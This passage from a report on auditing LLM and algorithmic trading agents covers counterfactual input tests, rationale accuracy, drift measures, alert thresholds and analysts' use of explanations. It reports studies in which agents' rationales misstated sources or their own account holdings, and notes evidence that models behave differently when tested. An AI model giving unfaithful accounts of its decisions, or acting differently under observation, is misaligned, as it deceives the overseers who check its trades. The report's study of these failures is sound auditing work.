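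Asking the agent what would have changed its decision is quicker than testing it, but the answer isn't reliable. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models tend to propose changes so large that they would obviously alter the outcome, and that there is a trade-off between proposing a small change and proposing one that works. Changing the input directly avoids this problem. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) describes the general test, which is to add something to the input and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the addition. In one example, adding the word "grayish" reversed a model's judgement about whether one sentence followed from another, but its explanation never mentioned the word.

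Choosing which uncited inputs to change is hard because an agent may receive hundreds. The engineer could start with the price trend, the tone of the commentary, the company's name and the fund's existing position. The engineer should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the company's offices. If that changes the orders about as much as changing the earnings does, the effect of the earnings is little evidence that the agent relied on them.

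Reruns must not send real orders. They also need recorded tool results, because a live search would return different news. If an altered input leads the agent to request something it didn't request the first time, the engineer has to supply a plausible result. Breeden noted evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use, so the altered inputs should look like ordinary ones.

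If each run takes 30 seconds, the 200 runs in the table take 100 minutes one after another, or two minutes if 50 run at once. Software can compare figures and order sizes in about a second, so it is practical to check every order that way. The reruns suit large trades, trades that can wait, and an overnight sample of the rest.

### What drives the forecasts of small models

*Momentum, Commentary Tone, and Earnings Surprise in LLM Financial Forecasts* (Khaybullina, 2026) reports the closest published experiment to this example. Khaybullina wrote artificial earnings announcements and independently reversed three things: the 20-day price trend, the tone of commentary that contained no facts, and whether earnings beat expectations. To reverse the third, she kept the earnings fixed and changed what analysts had expected, as in the brewer example. She gave each of six small models 2,016 prompts.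 The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the score for a positive forecast when each input changed from bad to good. The last column shows how often each model answered correctly when asked directly whether earnings had beaten expectations.

| Model | Price trend | Tone | Earnings surprise | Correct on the surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 4.0 | −0.2 | 55% |
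| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16.6 | 30.4 | −0.2 | 64% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6.3 | 6.5 | −0.1 | 51% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.8 | 45.0 | 6.6 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7 | 9.8 | 86.8 | 96% |

For the first four models, the earnings surprise had almost no effect on the forecast, and their accuracy in telling good results from bad ones was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Phi usually identified the surprise correctly, but the tone still affected its forecast far more. Only the largest model relied mainly on earnings, and the empty commentary still moved its forecast by almost 10 points.

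Some scores also depended on the answer format. When Khaybullina swapped the meanings of the letters A and B, TinyLlama's forecast changed direction in 83 per cent of cases. An engineer who alters an input should therefore keep the wording and layout of everything else unchanged.

The models answered directly without giving a rationale, so the experiment measured what influenced their answers, not whether a rationale would have mentioned those influences. The models are also much smaller than those a firm would probably choose for trading now. The results are a good reason to run the test on a current agent, but a firm can't use them to predict how that agent will do.

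### Where the reasoning and the trade come apart

An agent may reach a decision that doesn't follow from its analysis, or send an order that differs from its decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two failures in simulated poker, where a program can calculate a reasonable action for comparison.

Agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-Reasoner each played 200 hands. When Wang had them state their decision on a labelled line, their action differed from the stated decision in only 0.7 to 1.8 per cent of cases. When he had software guess the decision from the free text instead, the mismatch rate appeared to be 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini, mostly because the agents had mentioned several possible actions and the software picked the wrong one. A firm that searches rationales for words such as "buy"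 could make the same mistake.

The decisions were less reliable. In a separate run of 150 hands, Haiku had to write down its estimates and its rule before deciding. In about a third of the wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, the estimates were reasonable and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning when it needed only 16.7 per cent. Its rule required a raise, but it called, and its stated reason was that the hand was marginal. Nearly all such errors were too cautious. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically cut them from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

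Qu and Chen found a similar gap in trading, where agents' portfolios systematically failed to follow the agents' own analysis. They tested five models in a year-long backtest with a decision every two weeks, running each reliable set-up five times, and then did four weeks of simulated trading at live prices. On the paper's measure, the gap was 0.30 in the backtest and 0.23 at live prices, so it wasn't limited to historical data.

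*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its evidence doesn't show that agents' reasons led to their decisions. In a simulated market, the action that agents stated in their text strongly predicted their forecasts and orders, and the paper concludes that their reasoning "directly translates to their trading behavior". However, a stated action is already a decision, and Wang also found that agents carry out their decisions. An agent that decided first and made up the reasons afterwards would produce the same correlation.

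### How often the facts in rationales hold up

*AStockArena* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) makes the most thorough comparison of rationales with records. Thirteen models traded ten Chinese shares in a simulated account, each making three decisions a day over 82 trading days from March to June 2026. In 1,070 of the 3,198 decisions, an agent made trades that the researchers then examined. Two of the researchers labelled the trades independently, and two outside specialists helped settle disagreements.

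The checks found at least one gap at 73 per cent of the 1,070 decision points, ranging from 52 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most gaps concerned evidence: an agent distorted a source, cited one that contradicted its trade, or ignored an important fact, such as a large loss in the same document as the revenue growth it cited. Mistakes about the agent's own trading account varied far more between models. Haiku made them, or wrote something nobody could verify, at 49 per cent of its decision points, whereas the researchers found none for GPT-5.2. Qwen3 235B's reports did not match the trades in its account at 25 per cent of its decision points.

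The 73 per cent includes omissions, whose importance is a matter of judgement, and some cases that nobody could verify, so it is not a rate of false rationales. Each model had only one run, so part of the difference between models could be chance. More importantly, Liu and colleagues did not change the inputs to find out what caused the trades. The agent in the brewer example would pass their check on the accuracy of its sources, because the earnings figures are correct.

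Newer models may make fewer clerical mistakes. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol on the same historical data and found no errors in its orders or its account, but 43 per cent of its trading points still had evidence gaps. Part of the checking can be automated. When given the same materials, worked examples and a list of important facts, GPT-6 Pro matched the human labels about 94 per cent of the time.

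### Why profit is separate evidence

A profitable trade doesn't show that the agent gave its real reason, because an agent can give a false reason for a lucky or even a skilful trade. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 10.8 per cent in the Chinese simulation, more than any of the other 12 models, but 68 per cent of its trading points had gaps.

Liu and colleagues also removed the trades with evidence gaps and recalculated the results. Average returns rose by 8.9 percentage points, but this was within the range that random removal commonly produced. Removing equal numbers of purchases and sales at random raised returns by about 5.3 points on average. The improvement in returns relative to risk was larger than chance would usually give, so there may be a real connection between bad reasons and bad trades, but it is weaker than the 8.9-point rise suggests.

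Profits vary widely between markets and tests. Yu and colleagues ran 21 models for 50 trading days between August and October 2025. All made money on American shares, with returns from 1.8 to 6.3 per cent, but 17 lost money on a prediction market. GPT-4.1 had the best return on shares but lost 34 per cent on the prediction market. Yu and colleagues also had another model count what was mentioned in the rationales. News came up most often, but the count can't show whether it influenced the trades.

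Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* describes Alpha Arena, a contest in which eight models traded American technology shares under four sets of rules. Only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Under the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another 1,418. *AI cannot pick stocks*, by klementoninvesting, describes a test by researchers at Tsinghua University in which five of ten models beat the Chinese share index between January 2024 and April 2026. But once the researchers removed the effect of general market and style exposures, only one model had picked shares with any skill, and it gained just 0.2 per cent.

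Central banks are more concerned about many agents trading the same way at once. *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) runs with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, will compare rule-based and language-model fund managers in a simulated market. The BIS listed it as ongoing in June 2026, and it had published no results by late August. Agents' stated reasons could be particularly misleading here, because fifty agents might cite fifty different reasons for selling while all responding to the same fall in price. Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide stops for faulty agents. In April, however, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that firms were not yet using agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*.

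### Using rationales, and what to log with them

A rationale can still save an analyst time. Suppose a language-model agent had sold the brewer's shares on the morning of the stale article and written that it was selling because of a product recall announced that day. An analyst who remembered the recall from three days earlier would find the fault in seconds, whereas with the Shapley values she would have checked the price feed first. The rationale can be useful even if the agent is wrong about why it sold, because she can check the claim against the record and drop it if it doesn't help her find the fault.

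An analyst should not use an agent's stated reasons to rule out an influence on a trade or an unacceptable risk. The price trend may have affected the trade even if the agent didn't mention it, and an agent can give a sensible account of a risk that is too high. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) reports a test with 51 shares in which agents justified holding groups of shares that tended to move together, and a separate risk control cut those positions back. A firm that wants to restart an agent, or to explain a trade to its regulator, needs the results of the input tests as well as the agent's account.

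Besides the rationale, and the prompts, tool results and versions that already belong in the decision record, a firm should log:

- the decision, quantity and expected risk in labelled fields, so that software doesn't have to guess them from prose;
- a reference to the exact document or price behind each factual claim;
- whether the model wrote the rationale before or after it chose the order, and any messages between agents;
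- the order request, the response to it, including rejections, and the cash and holdings before and after;
- any reduction that a separate risk control made;
- the results of any reruns, with the inputs changed and the number of runs.

*Agentic Trading* (2026) recommends linking each written account of a trade to an order number and a fingerprint of the market data at that moment. If an agent writes that it waited because the gap between buying and selling prices was wide, an auditor can check the data to see whether it was.

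Qu and Chen go further and link their records in a chain, so that no one can improve a rationale after a loss without being noticed. Each record includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old record breaks its link to the next. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the firm should regularly send the latest one to a system that the trading desk can't edit.

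## Detecting unusual behaviour and setting alerts

Nobody can read an attribution or a rationale for every trade, so software has to pick out the strategies that need attention. It compares what a strategy is doing now with what it normally does, and sends an alert if the difference is large.

### What to monitor

Six measures cover most of the faults described so far, and each has its own gaps:

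| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Age and range of inputs | A frozen feed, an old article with a new timestamp, pence instead of pounds | Wrong values of a normal size and age |
| Order rate | An execution algorithm that keeps resending child orders | One order that is far too large |
| Position | Child orders that add up to more than their parent | Bad trades within the position limit |
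| Rejected orders | A limit in the wrong unit, or a strategy that keeps running into its limits | Bad orders that pass every check |
| Attributions | One input that contributes far more than usual | A fault that enlarges every contribution equally |
| Unexplained profit and loss | Losses that nobody anticipated | Faults that have not yet cost much |

The stale article in the brewer example would not show up in four of the six measures. The order was below its limits, so the order rate, the position and the rejections would look normal, and a mistake that cost about £100 would not stand out in the day's results. Only the attribution to news and the age of the article would look unusual, and the age would do so only if the software calculated it from the date the firm first received the text.

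Input checks matter most for models that learn from data, which Cohen and colleagues consider more sensitive to data errors than hand-built models. Software can run these checks before the model makes its forecast.

The position figure should also draw on a source outside the strategy, because an execution algorithm that fails to register its fills will keep buying while its own records show a normal position. RTS 6, whose UK text is in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to reconcile their logs with records from exchanges and brokers, and to do so in real time if the exchange or broker supplies the information in real time.

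One rejected or delayed order usually means little, but several in a row may mean something has changed. ESMA wants repeated soft blocks to alert the staff who monitor trading, so that they check for unusual activity. Otherwise a trader could override twenty warnings without anyone else noticing the pattern.

### How quickly an alert must arrive

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. The alerts must help staff spot unexpected trading by an algorithm, and must cover orders that trigger an exchange's circuit breaker, which interrupts trading after a sharp price move. The firm must then act as soon as possible, if necessary by withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. The FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations* sets the same five-second limit for exchanges' own alerts. For alerts about possible market manipulation, RTS 6 allows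 firms until the start of the next trading day, or until the end of that day if the process is partly manual.

Software that checks the order rate once a minute can easily miss the five-second deadline, because a burst of orders may begin just after a check. The firm therefore has to measure order rates, positions and rejections more or less continuously. Other measures detect a fault only after enough evidence has accumulated. Article 16 does not define "the relevant event", but for these slower measures it most naturally means the moment they cross their threshold. An alert can then meet the deadline even if it comes hours after the fault began.

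### Unexplained profit and loss

Suppose a strategy loses $400,000 in a day. That sounds alarming, but the strategy may simply have held shares on a day when shares fell. The firm first works out how much of the loss it can explain:

| Part of the loss | How the firm calculates it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Market | $10 million of exposure to a market that fell 1.5% | $150,000 |
| Sector | $5 million of exposure to a sector that fell 1% more than the market | $50,000 |
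| Costs | $80 million of trading at 5 basis points | $40,000 |
| Unexplained | What is left | $160,000 |
| **Total** | | **$400,000** |

If the unexplained part usually has a daily standard deviation of $40,000, today's figure is four standard deviations from its average of about zero. Under a normal distribution, a result at least this far from the average in either direction would occur about once in 63 years of trading. Financial results have extreme days more often than a normal distribution predicts. Under one common fat-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom, such a result would occur about once in 160 trading days. The loss deserves an investigation in either case, but its size alone does not prove a fault.

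An unexplained profit deserves the same investigation as an unexplained loss. A strategy that trades on wrong prices can make money by chance for a week, and a trading desk is less likely to question a gain than a loss.

The explained part of a loss can also hide a fault. If a software error makes the strategy buy and sell the same shares repeatedly, nearly all the loss will appear in the costs row, and the unexplained part will look normal. If an error doubles the strategy's position before the market falls, the extra loss will appear in the market row. This happens because the calculation uses the positions the strategy held, whether or not it should have held them. Analysts therefore need to compare each row with its values on normal days and also check the positions.

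Unexplained results can also appear when the strategy is working properly. If the firm's calculation leaves out a factor that affects the strategy, such as the price of barley for a portfolio of brewers, every large move in that price will produce one.

This measure is also slow. Suppose the unexplained $160,000 loss accumulates steadily over a trading day of six and a half hours. Random variation normally grows with the square root of time. After an hour, the strategy has lost about $25,000 against a typical variation of $16,000, which could easily be chance. An alert set at three times the typical variation for the time elapsed would trigger only after about 3 hours and 40 minutes, when the unexplained loss was about $90,000.

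The international Basel rules include a related test, called profit and loss attribution. A bank that wants to use its own model to calculate the capital for a trading desk must pass this test, as well as tests of the model's loss estimates (Better Regulation, *MAR32 Internal models approach*, 2020). The requirement to run the attribution test took effect in January 2023, and the test results affected minimum capital from January 2024 (BIS, 2020).

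Numerix's *P&L Attribution*, a software supplier's guide, explains that the P&L attribution test compares the trading system's daily results with those from the risk model, using the most recent 250. One part of the test measures whether the days rank similarly in the two series, and the other measures the largest gap between the series' distributions. The desk is graded on both parts and gets the worse grade. According to documentation from another supplier, MathWorks, a desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation is above 0.8 and the gap is below 0.09, and in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.7 or the gap is above 0.12.

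An earlier version of the test used the average and variance of the unexplained result directly, but in March 2018 the Basel Committee proposed replacing it (KPMG, 2018). The present test is useful for judging whether a risk model generally reflects what a desk does, but it can't replace a daily alert because one bad day hardly changes a correlation calculated over 250 days.

### Measuring drift in attributions

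Drift is a change over time in a model's inputs, outputs or attributions compared with a reference period. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which lenders use to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble those on whom they built a credit model. It compares the share of each group now, p, with its share in the reference period, q:

PSI = sum of (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

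Here ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no share has changed. Suppose that in the brewer strategy's forecasts, momentum normally accounts for 75 per cent of the total attribution, imbalance for 20 and news for 5. On the morning of the stale article, the attributions are 5, 1 and 3 basis points out of 9:

| Input | Usual share (q) | Share today (p) | (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q) |
|---|---|---|---|
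| Momentum | 75% | 56% | 0.06 |
| Imbalance | 20% | 11% | 0.05 |
| News | 5% | 33% | 0.54 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.65** |

News accounts for more than four-fifths of the index, so if an alert shows the separate terms, the analyst can also see where to look first.

By the customary thresholds, 0.65 is a very large change. A lender needs to take no action below 0.10, should consider investigating between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild its model above 0.25. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to an example in Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring and calls them arbitrary. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

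The thresholds do not work consistently even in lending, because they do not vary with sample size. If a lender sorts 100 borrowers into ten groups, chance alone will push the index above 0.10 roughly a third of the time. With a million borrowers, the index can stay below 0.10 while many thousands move between groups.

In large samples, ordinary significance tests flag changes that are too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer base that changes from 50 to 50.5 per cent male. With 100,000 customers, a standard test finds this change statistically significant, although it would not matter to a lender. A strategy that makes thousands of forecasts a minute would trigger such a test constantly.

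Lewis's thresholds are even less meaningful for the brewer. The shares in his example describe groups of people, but here they describe parts of a single forecast, which has no sample size. A single forecast will often differ from the monthly average for good reasons, and a genuine recall this morning would have produced the same 0.65. The firm should calculate the index for several months of its own forecasts to see which values are rare. If one ordinary forecast in ten exceeds 0.25, that threshold is useless for this strategy.

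Inputs that are usually inactive are also difficult to handle. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the index becomes infinite if a group is empty in one period and not in the other. On most mornings there is no news about the brewer, so the usual share for news might well be zero. An engineer can substitute a small number, but the choice affects the result. The news term would be 1.1 with a usual share of 1 per cent and 1.9 with 0.1 per cent.

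Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares for each input. For the brewer it is 56 + 11 + 5, or 72 per cent, so 28 per cent of the attribution has moved from one input to another. The overlap still works when a share is zero, and an analyst can understand it without understanding logarithms.

### When attributions stay the same

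Recent experiments suggest that a firm can't rely on attributions alone to detect drift. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained two kinds of tree model on data about consumer spending, reoffending, crime and credit, and on artificial data. They then distorted the inputs and compared which ones SHAP ranked as most important before and after.

In one test on the spending data, rescaling and shifting the numbers made XGBoost clearly worse at ranking cases. Its score fell from 0.85 to 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5, but its five most important inputs and their order did not change. When random noise was added to the crime data, another model's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.89, yet just one of its top three inputs kept its place. Someone who monitored only the ranking of inputs would have missed the first problem and investigated the second for little reason.

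Zafar and colleagues propose an alert whenever any one of several signals changes. The signals come from SHAP, a simple tree that imitates the model, an estimate of accuracy based on the model's own confidence, and a program for telling new inputs from old ones. This rule raised an alert in all 22 cases, but every case contained drift, so a program that always raised an alert would have done just as well. They acknowledge the danger of false alarms and alert fatigue, and suggest testing on data without drift next. None of their data came from trading.

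A ranking also discards much of the information in the attributions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) instead uses their whole distribution, training a second model to distinguish current attributions from those in the reference period. If the second model does better than chance, the original model is using its inputs differently. This method can detect a change in how two inputs combine even when the average attribution of each stays the same.

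The method does not use outcomes, so it cannot detect a change in the market such as the earlier case in which falling shares began to recover. Lenders may wait a year to learn whether a borrower repays, but a trading firm knows the result of a one-hour forecast after an hour, so it should track forecast errors alongside the attributions.

Retraining a model can also set off a drift alert, because it can change the attributions even when the inputs stay the same. *Desiderata for Explainable AI in statistical production systems* (Mougan, Kanellos and Gottron, 2021) describes this risk in data systems at the European Central Bank. The firm can replay the same decisions with the old and new versions to see how much of the change comes from the model, then use the new version's results as the reference for future alerts.

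### Why most alerts are false

A firm that checks 500 strategies every minute of the 390-minute American trading day makes 195,000 checks. If each check has only a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the firm gets 195 false alerts a day on average.

Suppose that two real incidents occur in a month of 21 trading days and the software catches 90 per cent of them. On average it raises 1.8 correct alerts a month and 4,095 false ones, so about one alert in 2,300 is real. False alerts far outnumber correct ones because incidents are so rare, even though the check is right 99.9 per cent of the time when nothing is wrong.

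In the earlier response-time budget, the monitor took 135 seconds to notice an alert, understand it and decide what to do. At that pace, 195 alerts would take her 7.3 hours, longer than the trading day. She will learn to dismiss alerts quickly, including the real one.

Requiring two signals to agree should greatly increase the share of alerts that are real, if the signals are independent and equally accurate. Both would give a false alert on the same check once in a million checks, or about four times a month. Both would catch 81 per cent of real incidents, giving 1.6 correct alerts a month, so about 28 per cent of alerts would be real. However, the firm would miss 19 per cent of incidents instead of 10, or between four and five a year instead of two or three.

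But the signals are rarely independent. On a turbulent morning, order rates, attributions and unexplained results all move at once, even when every strategy is working as intended. If each false alarm from one signal has a 10 per cent chance of being matched by a false alarm from the other, there are about 20 false alerts a day, and only about one alert in 250 is real.

A rule that requires two signals can also miss a real incident. If a price feed freezes, a check on the feed's age will detect this. But if the firm values its positions using the same feed, the profit and loss will barely move, so a rule that requires both signals won't raise an alert. The best pairs use different data, such as the age of a news item and the share price's reaction to it. Even these are only partly independent, so the firm has to measure how often they raise false alarms together.

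### Choosing thresholds and grouping alerts

An alert can be worth keeping even if it is rarely right. If catching an incident saves $250,000, an alert with a 1 in 2,300 chance of being real is worth about $110, far more than two minutes of a monitor's time costs. But one monitor cannot give 195 alerts a day proper attention. The firm would therefore do well to decide first how many she can investigate, perhaps ten a day, and then set thresholds that produce about that many.

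Alert thresholds should be based on the strategy's own history, not on the normal distribution. With 195,000 checks a day, a threshold of four standard deviations would produce about 12 false alerts a day under a normal distribution and 1,200 under the fat-tailed one mentioned earlier. The system should also compare current behaviour with past behaviour at the same time of day, since an order rate that is normal at the close may be very unusual at lunchtime.

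More frequent checks need stricter thresholds too. Checking every five seconds instead of every minute multiplies the number of checks by 12. With a false-alert rate of 0.1 per cent per check, this would produce up to 2,340 false alerts a day. The true figure would be lower because successive checks use much of the same data.

A firm can also set several thresholds for one measure. A mild deviation goes into a log, a larger one appears on the monitor's screen, and an extreme one triggers an automatic limit. Bank regulators use a similar scale when they count exceptions, the days on which a trading loss exceeds the model's estimate. Up to four exceptions in 250 trading days put the bank in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone and ten or more in the red, with higher capital requirements in the last two. The BIS accepts that an accurate model can end up in the amber zone. If the chance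 of an exception is 1 per cent each day, five or more will occur in 250 days about 11 per cent of the time.

Grouping related alerts reduces their number without making the checks less sensitive. The software can use fields already in the decision record to group alerts that share a data feed, model version or instrument and arrive within a few minutes of each other. If the news agency re-sends old articles about 300 companies, the monitor needs one alert that names the feed and lists the affected strategies. Three hundred separate warnings are easy to dismiss, as the Citigroup case in the next section shows.

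However, a second fault may begin while the monitor is dealing with the first, and she may miss it if the software adds every new alert to the existing group. The software should therefore alert her again when a group spreads to another kind of measure, for instance when rejected orders appear among the news warnings.

RTS 6 requires firms to review their systems for detecting market manipulation at least once a year, including how well the systems minimise both false alarms and missed cases. Other alerts are worth reviewing in the same way. False alarms are easy to count, but a firm usually learns about a missed incident only if it becomes expensive, so a review based on past alerts alone will tend to favour higher thresholds.

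### Drift too slow to trigger an alert

Suppose the strategy with a usual deviation of $40,000 develops a small fault that loses an extra $20,000 a day. A daily alert set at three deviations would take about 160 trading days on average to trigger, by which time the fault would have cost about $3.2 million.

A cumulative sum detects the fault much sooner. Each day the software takes the unexplained loss, subtracts an allowance of $10,000 and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. Ordinary gains and losses mostly cancel out, while the fault adds about $10,000 a day. With the threshold set at $320,000, the alert would go off after about 30 trading days, by which time the fault would have cost $600,000. If daily results are independent and normally distributed, each rule raises a false alarm about once every three years, so the faster detection does not come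 from a looser threshold.

Slow changes in attributions can also go undetected if the reference period keeps moving, as it does with the weekly recalibrations described earlier. Suppose news's share of the attribution rises by 2 percentage points a month, from 5 to 29 per cent over a year, while momentum's falls from 75 to 51 per cent. The PSI never exceeds 0.01 if the firm compares each month with the one before, but reaches 0.51 if it compares the end of the year with the start. The firm needs a fixed reference to detect slow changes and a recent one to help it find sudden faults.

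## Presenting explanations so that analysts find errors

Once an alert reaches the analyst, she has to work out whether the strategy is wrong. In several experiments, mostly outside trading, explanations of the model often left people more confident but no better at finding errors. In one experiment, a short warning that a case was unusual did help.

### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same forecasts, but only some could see how the model calculated them, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers also varied whether the model used two inputs or eight.

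In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw how the two-input model calculated its forecasts were the best at predicting them. But they followed the model's forecasts for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who had the eight-input black box followed theirs.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it much too high because it did not account for this odd combination. People who could see the calculation corrected the error less than people who could not. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small. In the second experiment, which used prices typical of the whole United States, the difference was about 0.35.

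Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. Their third experiment hinted at this. Its 1,000 participants estimated every price before they learned that there was a model, and transparency did no harm. However, everyone in that experiment estimated first, so the improvement might have come from another difference, such as the shorter training.

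The fourth experiment tested the idea directly. Half of the 800 participants saw a red message saying the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the model's bad forecast than people who saw no message, again by about 0.35 standard deviations. Without the message, people who saw the calculation did worse than those who didn't, as before, but with the message the two groups did not differ significantly.

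This is the best evidence for showing an analyst a specific warning, but the message appeared only on the two apartments that the model got badly wrong. A red message would probably have less effect on a trading desk, where most alerts are false.

The participants also differed from analysts on a trading desk. They were laypeople paid a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how well they did, and no losses were mounting while they thought. An analyst knows her market better and has more reason to concentrate, but she sees far more than eight numbers, so the same distraction may affect her more.

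### Professional fraud analysts

A closer comparison comes from Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. Three professional fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases that a retailer's model had rated as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. They could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases with each of seven displays:

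| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost through errors | Average time per decision | Frauds caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 49% |
| Data and the model's risk score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 49% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 38% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 41% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 39% |
| Data, score and randomly chosen inputs | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 39% |
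| Data, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 30% |

TreeInterpreter is another attribution method. The last two displays were placebos that looked like explanations but highlighted inputs unrelated to the score. In the revenue figure, a missed fraud costs nearly four times as much as a blocked genuine purchase of the same value.

The risk score made the analysts much faster. None of the three real explanations significantly improved their decisions over the score alone, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. The random inputs did about as well as SHAP. Even so, the analysts felt sure of 27 to 36 per cent of their decisions when they had a real explanation, compared with 24 per cent with only the score.

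The drop in frauds caught is based on only about 75 frauds per display, and the differences between the real explanations and the score alone were not statistically significant. With so few frauds, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. The analysts saw the explanations in a fixed order, with SHAP first and the placebos last, so they may have learned to ignore the explanations as the study went on.

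An earlier study by Jesus and colleagues, with the same retailer and the same three analysts, was more favourable to explanations. The score alone made the analysts less accurate, and adding explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in the retailer's actual review queue. Jesus and colleagues also counted every error equally and did not let the analysts pass a case on. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed all three conditions at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered most. A trading firm could easily repeat the earlier study's mistake by testing a new screen on alerts of which half are real.

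To learn what an explanation adds, a firm also has to compare alerts that include the explanation with the same alerts without it. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study in which five anaesthetists used a system with SHAP explanations to anticipate low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with the system than with their own knowledge alone, but its forecasts might have produced the whole improvement.

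Fraud review resembles trading supervision because professionals judge many alerts at about a minute each. The main difference is that a purchase waits for the analyst's decision, while a live strategy keeps trading. The study also had no planted fault for the analysts to find. The model was merely uncertain, and the explanations may have pointed to things experienced analysts would have noticed anyway.

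### Wrong data and wrong rules

An analyst has to distinguish bad data from a bad model, and an experiment published by the FCA suggests that one explanation may not work for both. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 British adults to judge an algorithm's decisions on five invented credit applications, and paid them for correct answers. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had received incorrect data, and others because its rule was poor.

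Each person received one of four explanations: a list of all the data available to the algorithm, a list of only the inputs that mattered, a combination of the two, or that combination plus the exact rule. On average, the list of all the data worked best. It helped people notice when the algorithm had ignored something relevant about the applicant, but it made them worse at noticing incorrect data.

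People who received more information about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but judged its decisions less well on average. Belton and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. More information leaves more to search through, and seeing a rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it instead of whether it was a good rule.

The stale article in the brewer example is a data error. If these results carry over to trading, a screen that lists every input and its age could make the one wrong age harder to notice. It is far from certain that they do, because the participants were members of the public and the lending rules were simplified. The participants also judged finished decisions and did not have to decide whether to stop an order.

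### When explanations make people follow advice

Over-reliance means following a system when it is wrong. Researchers often measure how far people follow advice by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose an analyst expects the brewer's shares to fall by 2 basis points, sees that the model forecasts a fall of 10, and changes her estimate to 8. She has moved 6 of the 8 basis points between her first estimate and the model's forecast, which gives the forecast a weight of 0.75. A high weight is good when the model is right but harmful when it has used a stale article, so a firm has to measure the weight separately for sound and faulty forecasts. In the third apartment experiment, transparency made no significant difference to this weight.

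Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, studied how explanations affect people's willingness to take advice. Participants ran a lemonade stand in an online game with small amounts of real money. Each day they decided how many cups to make, then saw an adviser's recommendation and could switch to it. The advice was perfect for several days, but on day 7 the adviser recommended making ten cups and nobody bought any.

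One group read only the recommended number of cups. Others also read that the recommendation was based on years of data, that it was based on their own previous sales and market demand, or that it was 90 per cent certain. Mentioning certainty increased the number of people who took the advice early on. The more detailed wordings also reduced the number who abandoned the algorithm after it failed. People were willing to pay more for the algorithm's advice when it came with an explanation.

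Returning to the adviser was sensible in this game because the advice became accurate again. If a trading model fails because of a fault that is still there, going back to relying on it will cost money. The wordings sounded like explanations and changed what people did, but they were not faithful. While the advice was accurate, the game set it equal to the upcoming demand, regardless of people's previous sales.

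The experiment measured adoption and trust, so it can't show whether explanations help people find errors. Still, its results are a reason to be wary of choosing a trading screen by asking staff which one they trust.

### How trading firms make sense of opaque models

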